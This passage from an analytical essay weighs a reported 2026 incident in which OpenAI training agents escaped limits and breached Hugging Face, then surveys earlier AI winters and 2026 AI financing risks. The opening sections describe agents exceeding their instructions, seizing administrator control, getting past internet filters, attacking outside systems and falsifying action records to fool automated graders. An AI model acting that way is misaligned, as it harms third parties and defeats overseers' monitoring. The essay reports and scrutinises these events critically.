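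Sceptics see the incident as a flawed test with weak security. OpenAI gave very persistent agents impossible hacking tasks, turned off the safeguards and left a shared service where the agents could reach it. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). People eventually contained the agents, and Hugging Face survived.

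The lack of hostility fits both readings, since Carlsmith's argument depends on machines finding power useful for other goals, not on their hating people. The impossible tasks also fit both. They explain why the agents looked for a workaround, and removing them would probably have prevented this attack. But OpenAI admits that it can't ensure every problem is solvable when it trains models at such a scale. The message board began in May with ordinary jobs, such as filling in a spreadsheet, that needed files the agents could not reach. Customers will also set impossible tasks by accident.

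Other facts give more reason to worry. The agents knew they were exceeding their instructions, so clearer instructions alone might not have stopped them. They also worked on hiding what they had done. METR found falsified records of actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them apparently small tests of the technique. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders or monitors use, but this is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that some of the transcripts OpenAI supplied contained false outputs. Both agree that the agents were almost always trying to fool an automated grader rather than a person.

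The best evidence for the sceptics is a test that OpenAI ran afterwards. When it gave the agents the instructions and software that its customers' products use, their tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are preliminary and OpenAI has a strong interest in them, but the drop would be large even if the figure were somewhat overstated. The agents' behaviour at the end also doesn't look like a bid for control. The main organiser seems to have given up on Hugging Face when it found nothing useful there, and some agents that lost their access just waited for it to come back.

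In Carlsmith's chain, the breach bears mainly on premise 3, about how much harder it is to build systems that don't seek power. Raising the probability of that premise from 40% to 60% because of the breach would raise his overall estimate from 5.1% to 7.7%. Someone impressed by the hundredfold drop might instead keep the 40% or lower it. The breach is very weak evidence about the later premises, because the damage was far below a trillion dollars and the agents never came close to controlling anything that people could not take back.

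### Why incident reports mislead in both directions

Incidents can make AI look more dangerous than it is because nobody reports the runs in which nothing happened. The impression also depends on which agents are counted. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, about the fewest that "tens of thousands" could mean, then at most 3.5% of them attacked Hugging Face (700 ÷ 20,000). Among the agents already established on the message board, the share was over 90%.

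The low figure offers limited reassurance because the number of agents that start an attack may matter more than the average. If the hundredfold drop applied to that figure, only seven agents in 20,000 would attack. But the attack spread because a few agents found a way in and told the others.

AI companies also control much of what outsiders learn about these incidents. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* says that companies often disclosed further breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Some breakouts may never have become public. OpenAI learned about the Hugging Face breach partly because Hugging Face had announced it, and a less expert victim might not have noticed the breach.

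Even METR's investigation was limited. OpenAI set the dates and could remove any non-public information, though METR says its report notes every removal that was important to the conclusions. The seven questions the two organisations agreed on did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine the causes of such incidents, which METR says could take weeks or months. In this case, the investigators had six days on site. METR also admits to worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again.

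The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and warns that this could have made the agents look more innocent, or more impressive and better coordinated, than they were.

The limited damage is also weak evidence that such incidents are harmless, because Hugging Face cut the agents off and an unexplained shutdown had already stopped most of the organisers. Nobody knows what the agents would have done with another week. But people do intervene in practice, so it would be wrong to count only what might have happened if they hadn't.

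### Did the warnings lead to timely action?

Both companies slowed down after these incidents, and their pauses are the best real test so far of the checkpoints argument, that people will see danger coming and stop it. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July it had shut down all work that used the research model's family, except for one version that it found and stopped on 29 July. It ended all training related to the model on 25 July. In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

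A second round of incidents followed in September. Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet filters and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to the agents that had probed government sites. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests.

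These pauses are evidence for the sceptics. No law required them, and both companies lost time in a race they badly want to win. Actual incidents seem to have persuaded companies to pause when the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter did not. The most encouraging case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved before release because of what it saw in its own tests.

But the pauses were short, and most of them came after agents had broken out. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than two months after the breach, and by November Mowshowitz was reviewing GPT-6.2 Astra. A pause of a few weeks is useful if the developer fixes the fault in that time, but the September breakout happened after the August pause, so the first repairs had not been enough.

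The events before the breach are stronger evidence against the argument. OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sign of agents reaching the internet and the attack on Hugging Face. It had an alert, an outage and proof that agents had seized administrator control of one of its systems, and it still restarted the tests within days. The staff who let the run continue in June had a checkpoint and could easily have stopped it, but they misjudged what they were seeing.

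## The earlier AI winters and their causes

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026 for a few weeks at a time. People who expect another AI winter predict a halt lasting years. The main support for this prediction is that funders have lost faith in AI twice before, in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s.

### Early promises and machine translation

AI's founders expected to succeed quickly. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to replace people in every function of an organisation, as the historian Thomas Haigh recalls in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

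Researchers had a financial reason to make ambitious promises. They needed large, expensive computers and had almost nothing to sell, so they depended on a few government agencies. The most important was the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, without formal competition or specific targets. The roboticist Hans Moravec later said that his colleagues delivered much less than they had promised DARPA, but felt they couldn't promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more.

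Machine translation lost its funding first. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University impressed newspapers with a computer that translated Russian into English, though it handled only 49 chosen sentences and a vocabulary of 250 words. American agencies then paid for a decade of research, hoping to read Soviet documents automatically. In 1964 the government asked seven scientists, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to assess the results. Their 1966 report found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. The National Research Council, which had spent about $20 million, ended its support. The committee had recommended more basic research on language and better tools for human translators, but funding fell steeply.

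### Lighthill and DARPA

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. In his report, published the next year, he supported practical automation and computer models of the brain, but thought the attempt to join them in a general-purpose robot had failed. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a program looks for a solution by trying sequences of actions, with b options at each of d steps, there are b^d possible sequences. With 10 options, five steps give a manageable 100,000 sequences, but twenty steps give 10^20, and a machine checking a million sequences a second would need about three million years. Methods that worked on a table of toy blocks therefore failed on real problems.

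Lighthill was right about the methods of his time, but he expected people to abandon general-purpose machine intelligence within 25 years. He noted that chess programs were no better than human amateurs, but 24 years after his report, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion.

The British government ended support for AI at most universities on the basis of the Lighthill report. Research continued at only a few, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex, and large-scale funding didn't return until 1983. Haigh says the report was meant to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. If so, some officials had lost faith before Lighthill started writing.

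In the United States, a 1969 amendment required military research money to serve a military purpose, and in 1973 Congress explicitly barred ARPA from funding anything else. Politicians were worried about the Pentagon's influence over universities during the Vietnam War, not about AI's results, but the change hurt the field because it depended on military grants that came with few conditions.

DARPA had also hoped for a system that pilots could talk to. Carnegie Mellon University built one that recognised spoken English only if the words came in a particular order, and in 1974 DARPA cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year. Moravec recalled hearing that officials wanted to teach some researchers a lesson by cutting contracts of $2 million a year to almost nothing. These figures cover single contracts, and Moravec's is hearsay, so they indicate the losses at a few laboratories rather than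 the fall in total funding.

### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

Haigh argues that there was no AI winter in the 1970s. The main society for AI researchers at the time, a special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, supposedly the worst years. He suggests that the whole field came to remember this period as bad because the people who gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs came from the few elite laboratories that lost funding.

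His figures show that interest in AI grew, but not that funding did, since joining a society costs far less than running a laboratory. In Britain, the loss of funding was severe and lasted about a decade. The 1970s therefore look like a real winter in Britain and a milder downturn in America.

Neural networks, the ancestors of today's language models, had their own winter. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with a single layer of adjustable connections could not learn some very simple patterns, such as "one or the other, but not both". Networks with more layers could, but nobody yet had a good way to train them. Funding for this work was scarce until the mid-1980s.

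### Expert systems

The next boom relied on expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a doctor, for example, and wrote rules linking symptoms and test results to infections. A separate program, the inference engine, combined the rules to reach a diagnosis. If the diagnosis was wrong, the engineer could follow the chain of rules back to the mistake and correct it.

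The showpiece was XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn customers' orders into complete computer configurations. It began with 480 rules. According to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, another of Haigh's columns, DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Other accounts give $40 million as the total over six years, so the saving is uncertain.

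Expert systems were brittle, failing badly on cases their rules did not quite cover. They had no common sense, could not learn, and coped poorly with incomplete information. Whenever a company's products or procedures changed, somebody had to rewrite the rules. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Few companies could afford that, particularly since AI specialists were even scarcer than the experts buyers had hoped to replace, and the shortage had pushed up wages.

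Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, adds that many of the systems automated only a small part of a job. Diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's day, so even a program that diagnosed well did little to raise the doctor's productivity. Demirer and colleagues found much the same in software forty years later: AI produced far more code but only somewhat more finished products.

A boom like this did not have to end badly. Relational databases, like expert systems, began as disputed academic ideas and reached the market through start-ups at about the same time. One of those start-ups, Oracle, became one of the world's most successful companies. Haigh thinks expert systems, unlike databases, failed because most companies never built up the skills to use them.

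### The collapse of 1987 and after

The hardware makers failed first. Companies such as Symbolics sold expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. By 1987, general-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others could run Lisp well for much less money, and within a year a market worth about half a billion dollars had disappeared. At that point, customers were rejecting the specialized machines more than AI itself. By the early 1990s, most of the Lisp companies had failed, and many customers had given up on expert systems too.

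Government programmes disappointed as well. In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set aside $850 million for the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could hold conversations, translate and reason like people. The project had not met these goals by 1991, and it ended the next year.

DARPA had responded to Japan in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. The agency promised Congress military products, including a self-driving land vehicle, and assumed that existing AI methods would be good enough once computers became faster. By 1985 it had spent $100 million and was running 92 projects. In 1987 Jack Schwartz took over the office in charge and cut AI funding "deeply and brutally", as the historian Pamela McCorduck put it. DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of that year. The initiative survived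 until 1993, but the Pentagon no longer believed AI was the way to get better computers than its rivals had, and DARPA had moved its attention to high-performance computing.

One AI project that survived the cuts was DART, a program that planned military transport. The armed forces used it in the Gulf War of 1991, only a few years after DARPA's deepest cuts, and by a widely repeated estimate it had repaid 30 years of DARPA's spending on AI by 1995.

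### What the 1984 panel warned of

In 1984, a panel at the main American AI conference discussed whether the boom, then near its height, would end in disaster. According to the usual account, which goes back to Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI, Minsky and Roger Schank of Yale warned of a chain reaction in which researchers become pessimistic, the press follows, funders make severe cuts, and serious research ends. Minsky was not on the panel, and some later versions of the story instead name John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had designed XCON.

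*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel discussion chaired by Drew McDermott of Yale. He described a worst case, which he thought unlikely, in which the Strategic Computing Initiative collapsed within five years, Japan gave up, every start-up failed, large companies lost interest, and researchers renamed their projects because nobody would pay for AI.

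Schank was afraid of big business, not the press, which he called "completely and utterly irrelevant". Large companies were setting up AI groups whose members had often learned the subject from a book. When those groups disappointed, he said, company presidents would complain to the Secretary of Defense, and government funding would disappear too.

John McDermott doubted that disappointment would lead to cuts. He argued that someone who hoped for a marvellous system and got a useful one would still be better off than before, and would learn to expect less. Ron Ohlander of DARPA was even more confident. When an audience member asked him about the cuts to speech research in the 1970s, he replied that the chances of the same thing happening again were "nil".

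Events came very close to Drew McDermott's worst case, but they fit the chain reaction less well. Researchers did worry first, by about three years, though most of the panel expected the field to survive. The press seems to have mattered little. In the 1970s the cuts came from decisions by expert committees, Congress and DARPA's managers. In the 1980s the downturn came from customers, cheaper computers, a new official at DARPA and pressure on the federal budget. Haigh's counts of English texts show mentions of AI rising throughout the 1970s and falling sharply only in the 1990s, after spending on AI had begun to fall. Many of these texts are books, which take years to write, so the counts can't establish the exact order.

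Schank's explanation is better supported. Companies did set up AI groups, which disappointed them. But neither Haigh nor Senator describes executives turning the Pentagon against AI, and DARPA had enough failures of its own to explain the cuts.

### The research that continued

The last step, the end of serious research, did not happen. Haigh writes in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that he has seen no evidence of AI courses disappearing or of professors leaving in large numbers. Younger people suffered more because grants became harder to get and there were fewer places for students. Attendance at AI conferences fell from its peak in 1986 to a low around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

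Researchers developed many of the ideas behind today's AI in those years. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicised backpropagation, a way to train networks with several layers, which overcame the limit that Minsky and Papert had found. In 1988 Judea Pearl published a book that gave AI a way to handle uncertainty by reasoning with probabilities. IBM's speech researchers, who did not call their work AI, trained their system on a huge collection of text instead of writing grammar rules. Much of the text came from the company's own antitrust cases. They extended the method to translation by the end of the 1980s. By 1996 neural networks were reading cheques for banks. Later work on machine translation, the field that lost its funding after ALPAC, inspired the attention mechanism on which today's language models depend.

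The AI label fell out of favor more than the work did. People described their projects as machine learning, pattern recognition or business logic instead. At the 1984 panel, an audience member from one of America's 50 largest companies said their group was already trying to drop the term AI. Senator's counts from a conference on AI applications in regular use show the same shift. In 1989 the conference had 30 papers, with "expert" in six titles and "knowledge" in six. In 1995 it had 17 papers, with "expert" in one title and "knowledge" in three. The number of papers fell by almost half, while the use of these words in titles fell by two-thirds.

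Twenty-six years passed between the 1986 paper on backpropagation and AlexNet, a neural network that easily won an image-recognition contest in 2012. More funding might have shortened that time, but nobody can say by how much, because the method also needed data and computing power that did not exist in the 1980s. The field's founders did not see the recovery coming. In 2011, the year before AlexNet, MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* reported that several of them harshly criticized decades of slow progress and wanted a return to the curiosity-driven research of the early years.

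### Money, talent and a rival did not prevent it

AI had money, talent and national-security interest behind it in the 1980s, and a winter still followed. People who think it now has too much of all three for another winter to happen have to account for this. Estimates put investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985 alone, and IBM, General Electric and General Motors were among the companies building them. Talent was so scarce that, according to Schank, a DARPA official complained of having more research money than researchers to spend it. A few months' experience was enough to get a well-paid job.

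Edward Feigenbaum, who pioneered expert systems, warned that Japan would overtake America in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and he called for a national effort on the scale of the space shuttle. Britain responded to Japan with a £350 million programme, and Europe started its own.

The shortage of talent made the collapse worse. It raised the cost of maintaining expert systems and led companies to staff their AI groups with people who were likely to disappoint them. Senator thinks that researchers who expected to choose among sponsors also discouraged future sponsors. Rivalry with Japan did not protect the field, since DARPA cut its AI work in 1987, when Japan's project still had five years to run.

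An AI winter can therefore follow even when money, talent and a rival are all present. Anyone who cites these as reasons not to expect one today has to show that they are now so much larger, or so different in kind, that they would prevent it this time.

### How the present boom differs

Senator puts corporate investment in AI in 2024 at more than $252 billion. Prices had roughly tripled since 1985, so this is over 80 times the 1985 sum in real terms. The comparison is rough, because the 2024 figure includes mergers and acquisitions, while much of the money in 1985 went to companies' own AI departments. But the gap would still be enormous after a large correction.

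The difference in users may matter more. When an audience member at the 1984 panel asked for examples of successful systems, John McDermott named several, but admitted that outside DEC he did not know how widely people used them or how much they saved. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users by January 2023, two months after its release. AI companies now collect revenue from individual subscribers as well as businesses, so a few disappointed executives or officials could not end demand. Some of the richest companies in the world now supply the specialised hardware, which used to come from small firms selling mainly to laboratories.

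The technology also differs from expert systems, which failed mainly because engineers had to write every rule by hand. This made larger systems more expensive to build and maintain. A language model learns from text instead. Haigh's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, describes AI's earlier history as mostly disappointing, with methods that impressed people on toy problems failing to scale up. Language models have so far improved as companies made them larger and trained them longer.

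The present boom's greater size is partly a disadvantage, because today's spending needs far more revenue to justify it, whereas companies in 1985 could write off a billion dollars without much trouble. Senator thinks the boom could end in disillusionment, as it did for expert systems; in a slow deflation as people learn what the technology is good for; or in a transformation of the world that justifies the excitement. He hopes for the slow deflation and thinks it is the most likely outcome.

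Two cases are also too few to support a confident forecast. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a short record, is:

probability = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Here n is the number of past booms and s is the number that ended in a winter. Two winters from two booms give a probability of 75%. If Haigh is right that only the 1980s boom ended in a winter, and the 1960s don't count as a boom, then one winter from one boom gives 67%. With no past booms, the rule gives 50%. The record therefore raises the estimate only modestly, and even the 75% figure doesn't indicate when a winter would come.

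Historians do not agree on how deep or widespread the second winter was. Haigh calls it a two-decade slump, while Senator places it between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s. Haigh notes that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the familiar account may mainly apply to the United States and Britain.

### Winters that did not come

Since AlexNet's success, people have repeatedly said that another winter was near. In May 2018 Filip Piekniewski, who worked on computer vision, argued in a blog post called *AI Winter Is Well on Its Way* that deep learning did not scale well and that self-driving cars would damage its reputation. Self-driving cars did take years longer than companies had promised, and Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020. But investors did not abandon AI, and language models soon became the new centre of interest.

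The December 2019 blog post *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* observed that much of the 1984 transcript could have been written in 2019. The post described a mood among researchers and did not predict a collapse. In January 2020 the BBC asked in a headline whether AI was on the cusp of a winter, and OpenAI published GPT-3 that May.

Gary Marcus wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, because making models larger would not make them reliable. ChatGPT came out that November. In August 2023 he asked whether generative AI might be a dud whose revenue would never justify the companies' valuations. Investors put far more money into generative AI over the next two years. His complaint about reliability has held up better than his doubts about investment, since models still make confident mistakes.

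The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 brought the loudest warnings. Many users had expected a leap but found a modest improvement. Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this, and Senator noted soon afterwards that the release had made people more sceptical that scaling up current methods would lead to AGI. Six months later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at more than three times its figure for GPT-5.

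Most of these writers predicted that the technology would stall, and only some predicted that the money would run out. They were wrong about the timing, which is a reason to discount the next such prediction but doesn't rule out a winter. Conference attendance was still rising two years after Drew McDermott described his worst case at the 1984 panel, so anyone judging it in 1986 would probably have called it a false alarm.

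## Whether the money could run out now

Since 2012, people who predicted another AI winter have mostly expected the technology to stall, but in autumn 2026 the worry was that funding would run out. AI shares fell sharply in October and November, and Gary Marcus wrote an essay called *The great Generative AI unraveling*. Falling share prices threaten research if they persuade lenders and investors to stop paying for chips and data centres. AI companies also rely on borrowed money far more than they did a year ago.

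### How a collapse could happen

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly chips and data centres) for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results. The industry calls them hyperscalers because they run computing centres on an enormous scale, both for their own products and to rent out. They have to build before they know how much customers will pay, and they can't get the money back if customers pay less than expected.

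Until recently, profits and shareholders' money covered most of the cost of AI infrastructure. Realtid's *IMF* reports that in October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said that for this reason a fall in AI shares need not spread to the financial system. Profits and shareholders' money cover less of the cost now. In 2026 most hyperscalers spent more on AI infrastructure than their businesses brought in, according to European Central Bank (ECB) findings reported in Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. They have borrowed to cover the difference. Their share of the world's new investment-grade bonds (those from companies with good credit ratings) has risen from less than 1% in 2024 to 10%, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*.

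Debt makes a disappointment more dangerous because lenders expect payment on fixed dates. Shareholders can wait for a fallen share price to recover, but a company that misses a debt payment may go bankrupt. Its lenders then become more cautious about every similar company, including healthy ones.

Besides issuing bonds, the hyperscalers have signed leases, purchase agreements and guarantees that do not appear as debt in their accounts. The Bank of England estimates that their debts and these other commitments together exceed $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Realtid reports an ECB estimate of more than $4 trillion for the off-balance-sheet commitments alone. The two central banks do not clearly agree on what these companies owe, which suggests that an ordinary lender would also have trouble working it out.

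Chips also lose their value quickly. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion, repayable evenly over ten years, to buy chips that earn money for five. When the chips need replacing, it still owes $5 billion on the old ones and has to borrow again for the new ones. This works as long as lenders are willing. According to the ECB, much of the debt used to buy advanced chips will outlast their useful life. Better chips can shorten that life further, and Nvidia took in nearly $20 billion from its new Vera Rubin products in their first quarter of full shipments.

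### Suppliers that pay their customers

In circular financing, a supplier invests in its customers or guarantees their debts, and the customers buy its products. For example, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker records $10 billion in sales and owns part of the AI company. Nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything yet, but the higher sales may lift the chipmaker's share price and help both companies raise more money.

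*Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) summarises an IMF review of 14 of these deals since 2023. They involved about $300 billion in equity (payments for a share of ownership) and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. Even if all the equity and debt went towards keeping those promises, outside customers would ultimately have to supply the remaining $450 billion or so, plus the money to repay the debt.

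Circular financing can be legitimate. A carmaker does something similar when it lends people money to buy its cars, and the loans are sound if the buyers can repay them. But a supplier and its customer can fail together. If an AI company missed its revenue targets and cut its orders, the chipmaker would lose sales just as its stake in that company lost value. Lenders who had financed the company's data centres would lose the expected rent, and a chipmaker that had guaranteed the rent would have to pay it. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on a data-centre campus in Ohio built for OpenAI, one of its customers.

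The industry also depends on a few companies. Hyperscalers supplied about 56% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its latest quarter, so a decision by three or four boards to spend less would hurt Nvidia badly. OpenAI and Anthropic have in turn promised much of the revenue that hyperscalers and other data-centre owners expect. In the 1980s, companies disappointed by expert systems could abandon them without bankrupting one another. Today's AI companies are tied together by guarantees and shareholdings, so one company pulling back might bankrupt others.

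### The autumn fall

In *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, an outside commentary in Fortune, Minevich (2026) collects the most worrying figures from other outlets. Some of these figures mean less than they seem to.

The largest figure comes from CNBC, which reported that by 17 November Nvidia had lost nearly $2 trillion in market value, over 30%, since its record on 6 October. But Jensen Huang, who had led the company for 33 years, resigned on 12 November. CBS News' *Nvidia on track to lose more than $700 billion in value* says he resigned after reports of an affair with a woman whom US intelligence agencies believed to be a Chinese asset. Nvidia needs American permission to sell many of its chips abroad, so investors had reasons to sell that were unrelated to demand for AI. Dan Ives, an analyst, valued the shares at $300 if Huang stayed and $225, a quarter less, if he left.

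The scandal cannot explain the whole fall. Nvidia's shares had reached about $244 in October, and CBS News' figures imply that they had already fallen by about a fifth, to roughly $190, just before the reports. Roughly a third of the total fall came afterwards, and that part is very weak evidence about AI. The earlier part is better evidence that investors had become less optimistic, though interest rates were also rising. Higher rates reduce what investors will pay today for profits they expect years from now, and AI shares depend on distant profits more than most shares do.

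Minevich's second warning sign is CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips with borrowed money and rents out the computing power. In October the yield on its bonds due in 2031 passed 16%. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer would earn if the company paid in full, so a high yield means investors want a lot of compensation for the risk of default. Minevich cites Reuters for a nearly 63% chance that CoreWeave will default within five years, or about 18% a year. Such estimates tend to overstate how often companies default, because they usually come from market prices, which include the extra return investors demand for taking risks.

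CoreWeave's trouble is still more informative than Nvidia's, because lenders doubted CoreWeave even though Nvidia had already agreed to buy any computing capacity it could not sell up to 2032. Minevich says lenders were demanding higher yields and stricter conditions from AI borrowers generally. However, lenders who distrust CoreWeave may still be willing to lend to Microsoft.

Minevich, citing Bloomberg, reports Morgan Stanley's estimate that companies will issue about $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026. That is more than double the 2025 total, so a lot of money is at risk, but it also means that companies can still borrow. By the end of May they had issued $236 billion, or about $47 billion a month. NDTV Profit's *AI Debt, Iran Conflict Can Deepen Financial Market Risks, BoE Warns* reports that Morgan Stanley's total had reached about $450 billion by the end of September. If Morgan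 Stanley counted both figures in the same way, borrowing rose to about $53 billion a month from June through September.

Venture funding for AI already seems to be collapsing. Minevich gives totals from a website called AI Funding Tracker of $239.1 billion in the first quarter, $153.1 billion in the second and $103.3 billion in the third, a fall of 57%.

But a few enormous deals inflated the first quarter. TechTarget's *Is the AI bubble about to burst, or is it recalibrating?* cites the data company Crunchbase, which found that AI start-ups took about 80% of the world's venture money in that quarter and that nearly 65% of all venture money went to Anthropic, OpenAI, Waymo and xAI. Those four received about four-fifths of the AI money. If the same share applies to the tracker's total, all other AI companies together got about $45 billion. The total could therefore fall by more than half because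 those four raised less, even if smaller companies raised more. The tracker's total for the first nine months, about $495 billion, already exceeds Crunchbase's figure of just over $400 billion for all of 2025, though the two figures are counted differently.

The size of the market fall depends on which shares people count. The average company whose business is purely AI was down 53% by late 2026, according to NDTV Profit's columnist, who leaves out cash-rich companies such as Google and Meta. Morningstar reports that Nasdaq Composite companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value in the week of 16 November, then recovered part of it. But major share indices fell only about 4–6% over three months, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Investors were selling AI companies much faster than everything else, as one would expect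 if they had changed their minds about AI but not about the whole economy.

### Customers are still paying

On 17 November, five days after Huang left, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, up 103% from a year earlier. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110%. The fall in its shares did not reflect a fall in sales.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* breaks the sales down by customer. Sales to hyperscalers rose 71% in a year, to $60.1 billion. Sales to a second group, which includes AI cloud companies, industrial businesses and others, rose 195%, to $47.5 billion. CoreWeave is an AI cloud company, so some of Nvidia's fastest growth may come from customers with the weakest credit. The sales figures also reflect past demand, because customers placed many of these orders months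 earlier.

Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity from its suppliers reached $390 billion, up from $279 billion three months before and $119 billion three months before that. Its managers would hardly have signed so many contracts if they expected orders to dry up. But if they have misjudged demand, Nvidia will have to pay for memory chips it can't use, including much of the $203 billion worth it expects to receive in the financial year that begins in early 2027.

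AI companies' revenue is the best evidence against a collapse. The reporter Andrew Moran notes that Anthropic's stock-market filing lists revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) gives $16.2 billion for the first half, which leaves $17 billion for the third quarter, more than in the previous two quarters combined. At that pace Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year.

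OpenAI publishes less, but Axios reported on 29 September, citing unnamed people, that its annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, up from an annual rate of more than $20 billion in 2025. This is a run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a year, so OpenAI had not earned $70 billion. Even so, both companies were growing far faster than the McKinsey survey of firms' returns from AI might suggest. Customers may be paying for benefits that have yet to appear in their profits, or for experiments they will later cancel.

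### The Anthropic offering

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion by selling 980 million at $83 each, above the $70–78 it had first proposed. The price opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price. Stan reports that major American share indices fell to seven-month lows that same day because of worries about AI. Investors who wanted to abandon the industry could easily have declined to buy the shares.

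Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls Anthropic's initial public offering the largest in history. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, compared with the $75 billion SpaceX initially raised in June. SpaceX's total rose to $85.7 billion after its banks bought extra shares, and Anthropic's would rise to up to $93.5 billion if its own banks bought all the extra shares on offer. Which offering was larger matters less than the fact that two companies with large AI businesses raised such sums within six months.

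However, some of the demand did not come from independent investors. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* reports that Anthropic raised another $26 billion privately from AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. These companies make chips or rent out computing power, so about a quarter of Anthropic's new money came from the industry that supplies it. Funds that copy a share index must buy whatever is in it, whether or not the price makes sense, and the research firm Intropic estimates that they will buy up to 30% of the shares in the public offering by the end of the year.

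A good first day of trading doesn't guarantee much, either. According to NDTV Profit's columnist, SpaceX also started well, then lost close to half its value in a month. But Anthropic's offering gave it more than $80 billion, which it keeps even if its share price later falls.

Anthropic will need the money. It has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments to partners including Amazon and Google, or about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. If revenue grew fourfold and then stopped growing, the commitments would still equal more than three years of revenue. Anthropic also lost $104 billion in nine months. Much of that was a one-off charge, so the company is using up cash far more slowly than the loss suggests, but it still has to become profitable before its own business can cover such commitments.

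OpenAI plans to sell shares in 2027, which leaves it dependent on private investors, lenders and suppliers for longer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, though he has an interest in saying so. OpenAI's offering will be a better test of that demand than Anthropic's if the market is still falling by then.

### One year of spending against AI revenue

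A simple calculation shows how far revenue has to go. Suppose the $725 billion that the four hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026 buys equipment that lasts five years:

$725 billion ÷ 5 = $145 billion a year

Customers would have to pay at least this much each year to cover the equipment alone, before electricity, staff or profit. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace of $68 billion a year and OpenAI's reported $70 billion add up to $138 billion, so the two leading AI companies were together taking in nearly enough to cover one year's worth of equipment. Their combined revenue for 2025 would have fallen far short.

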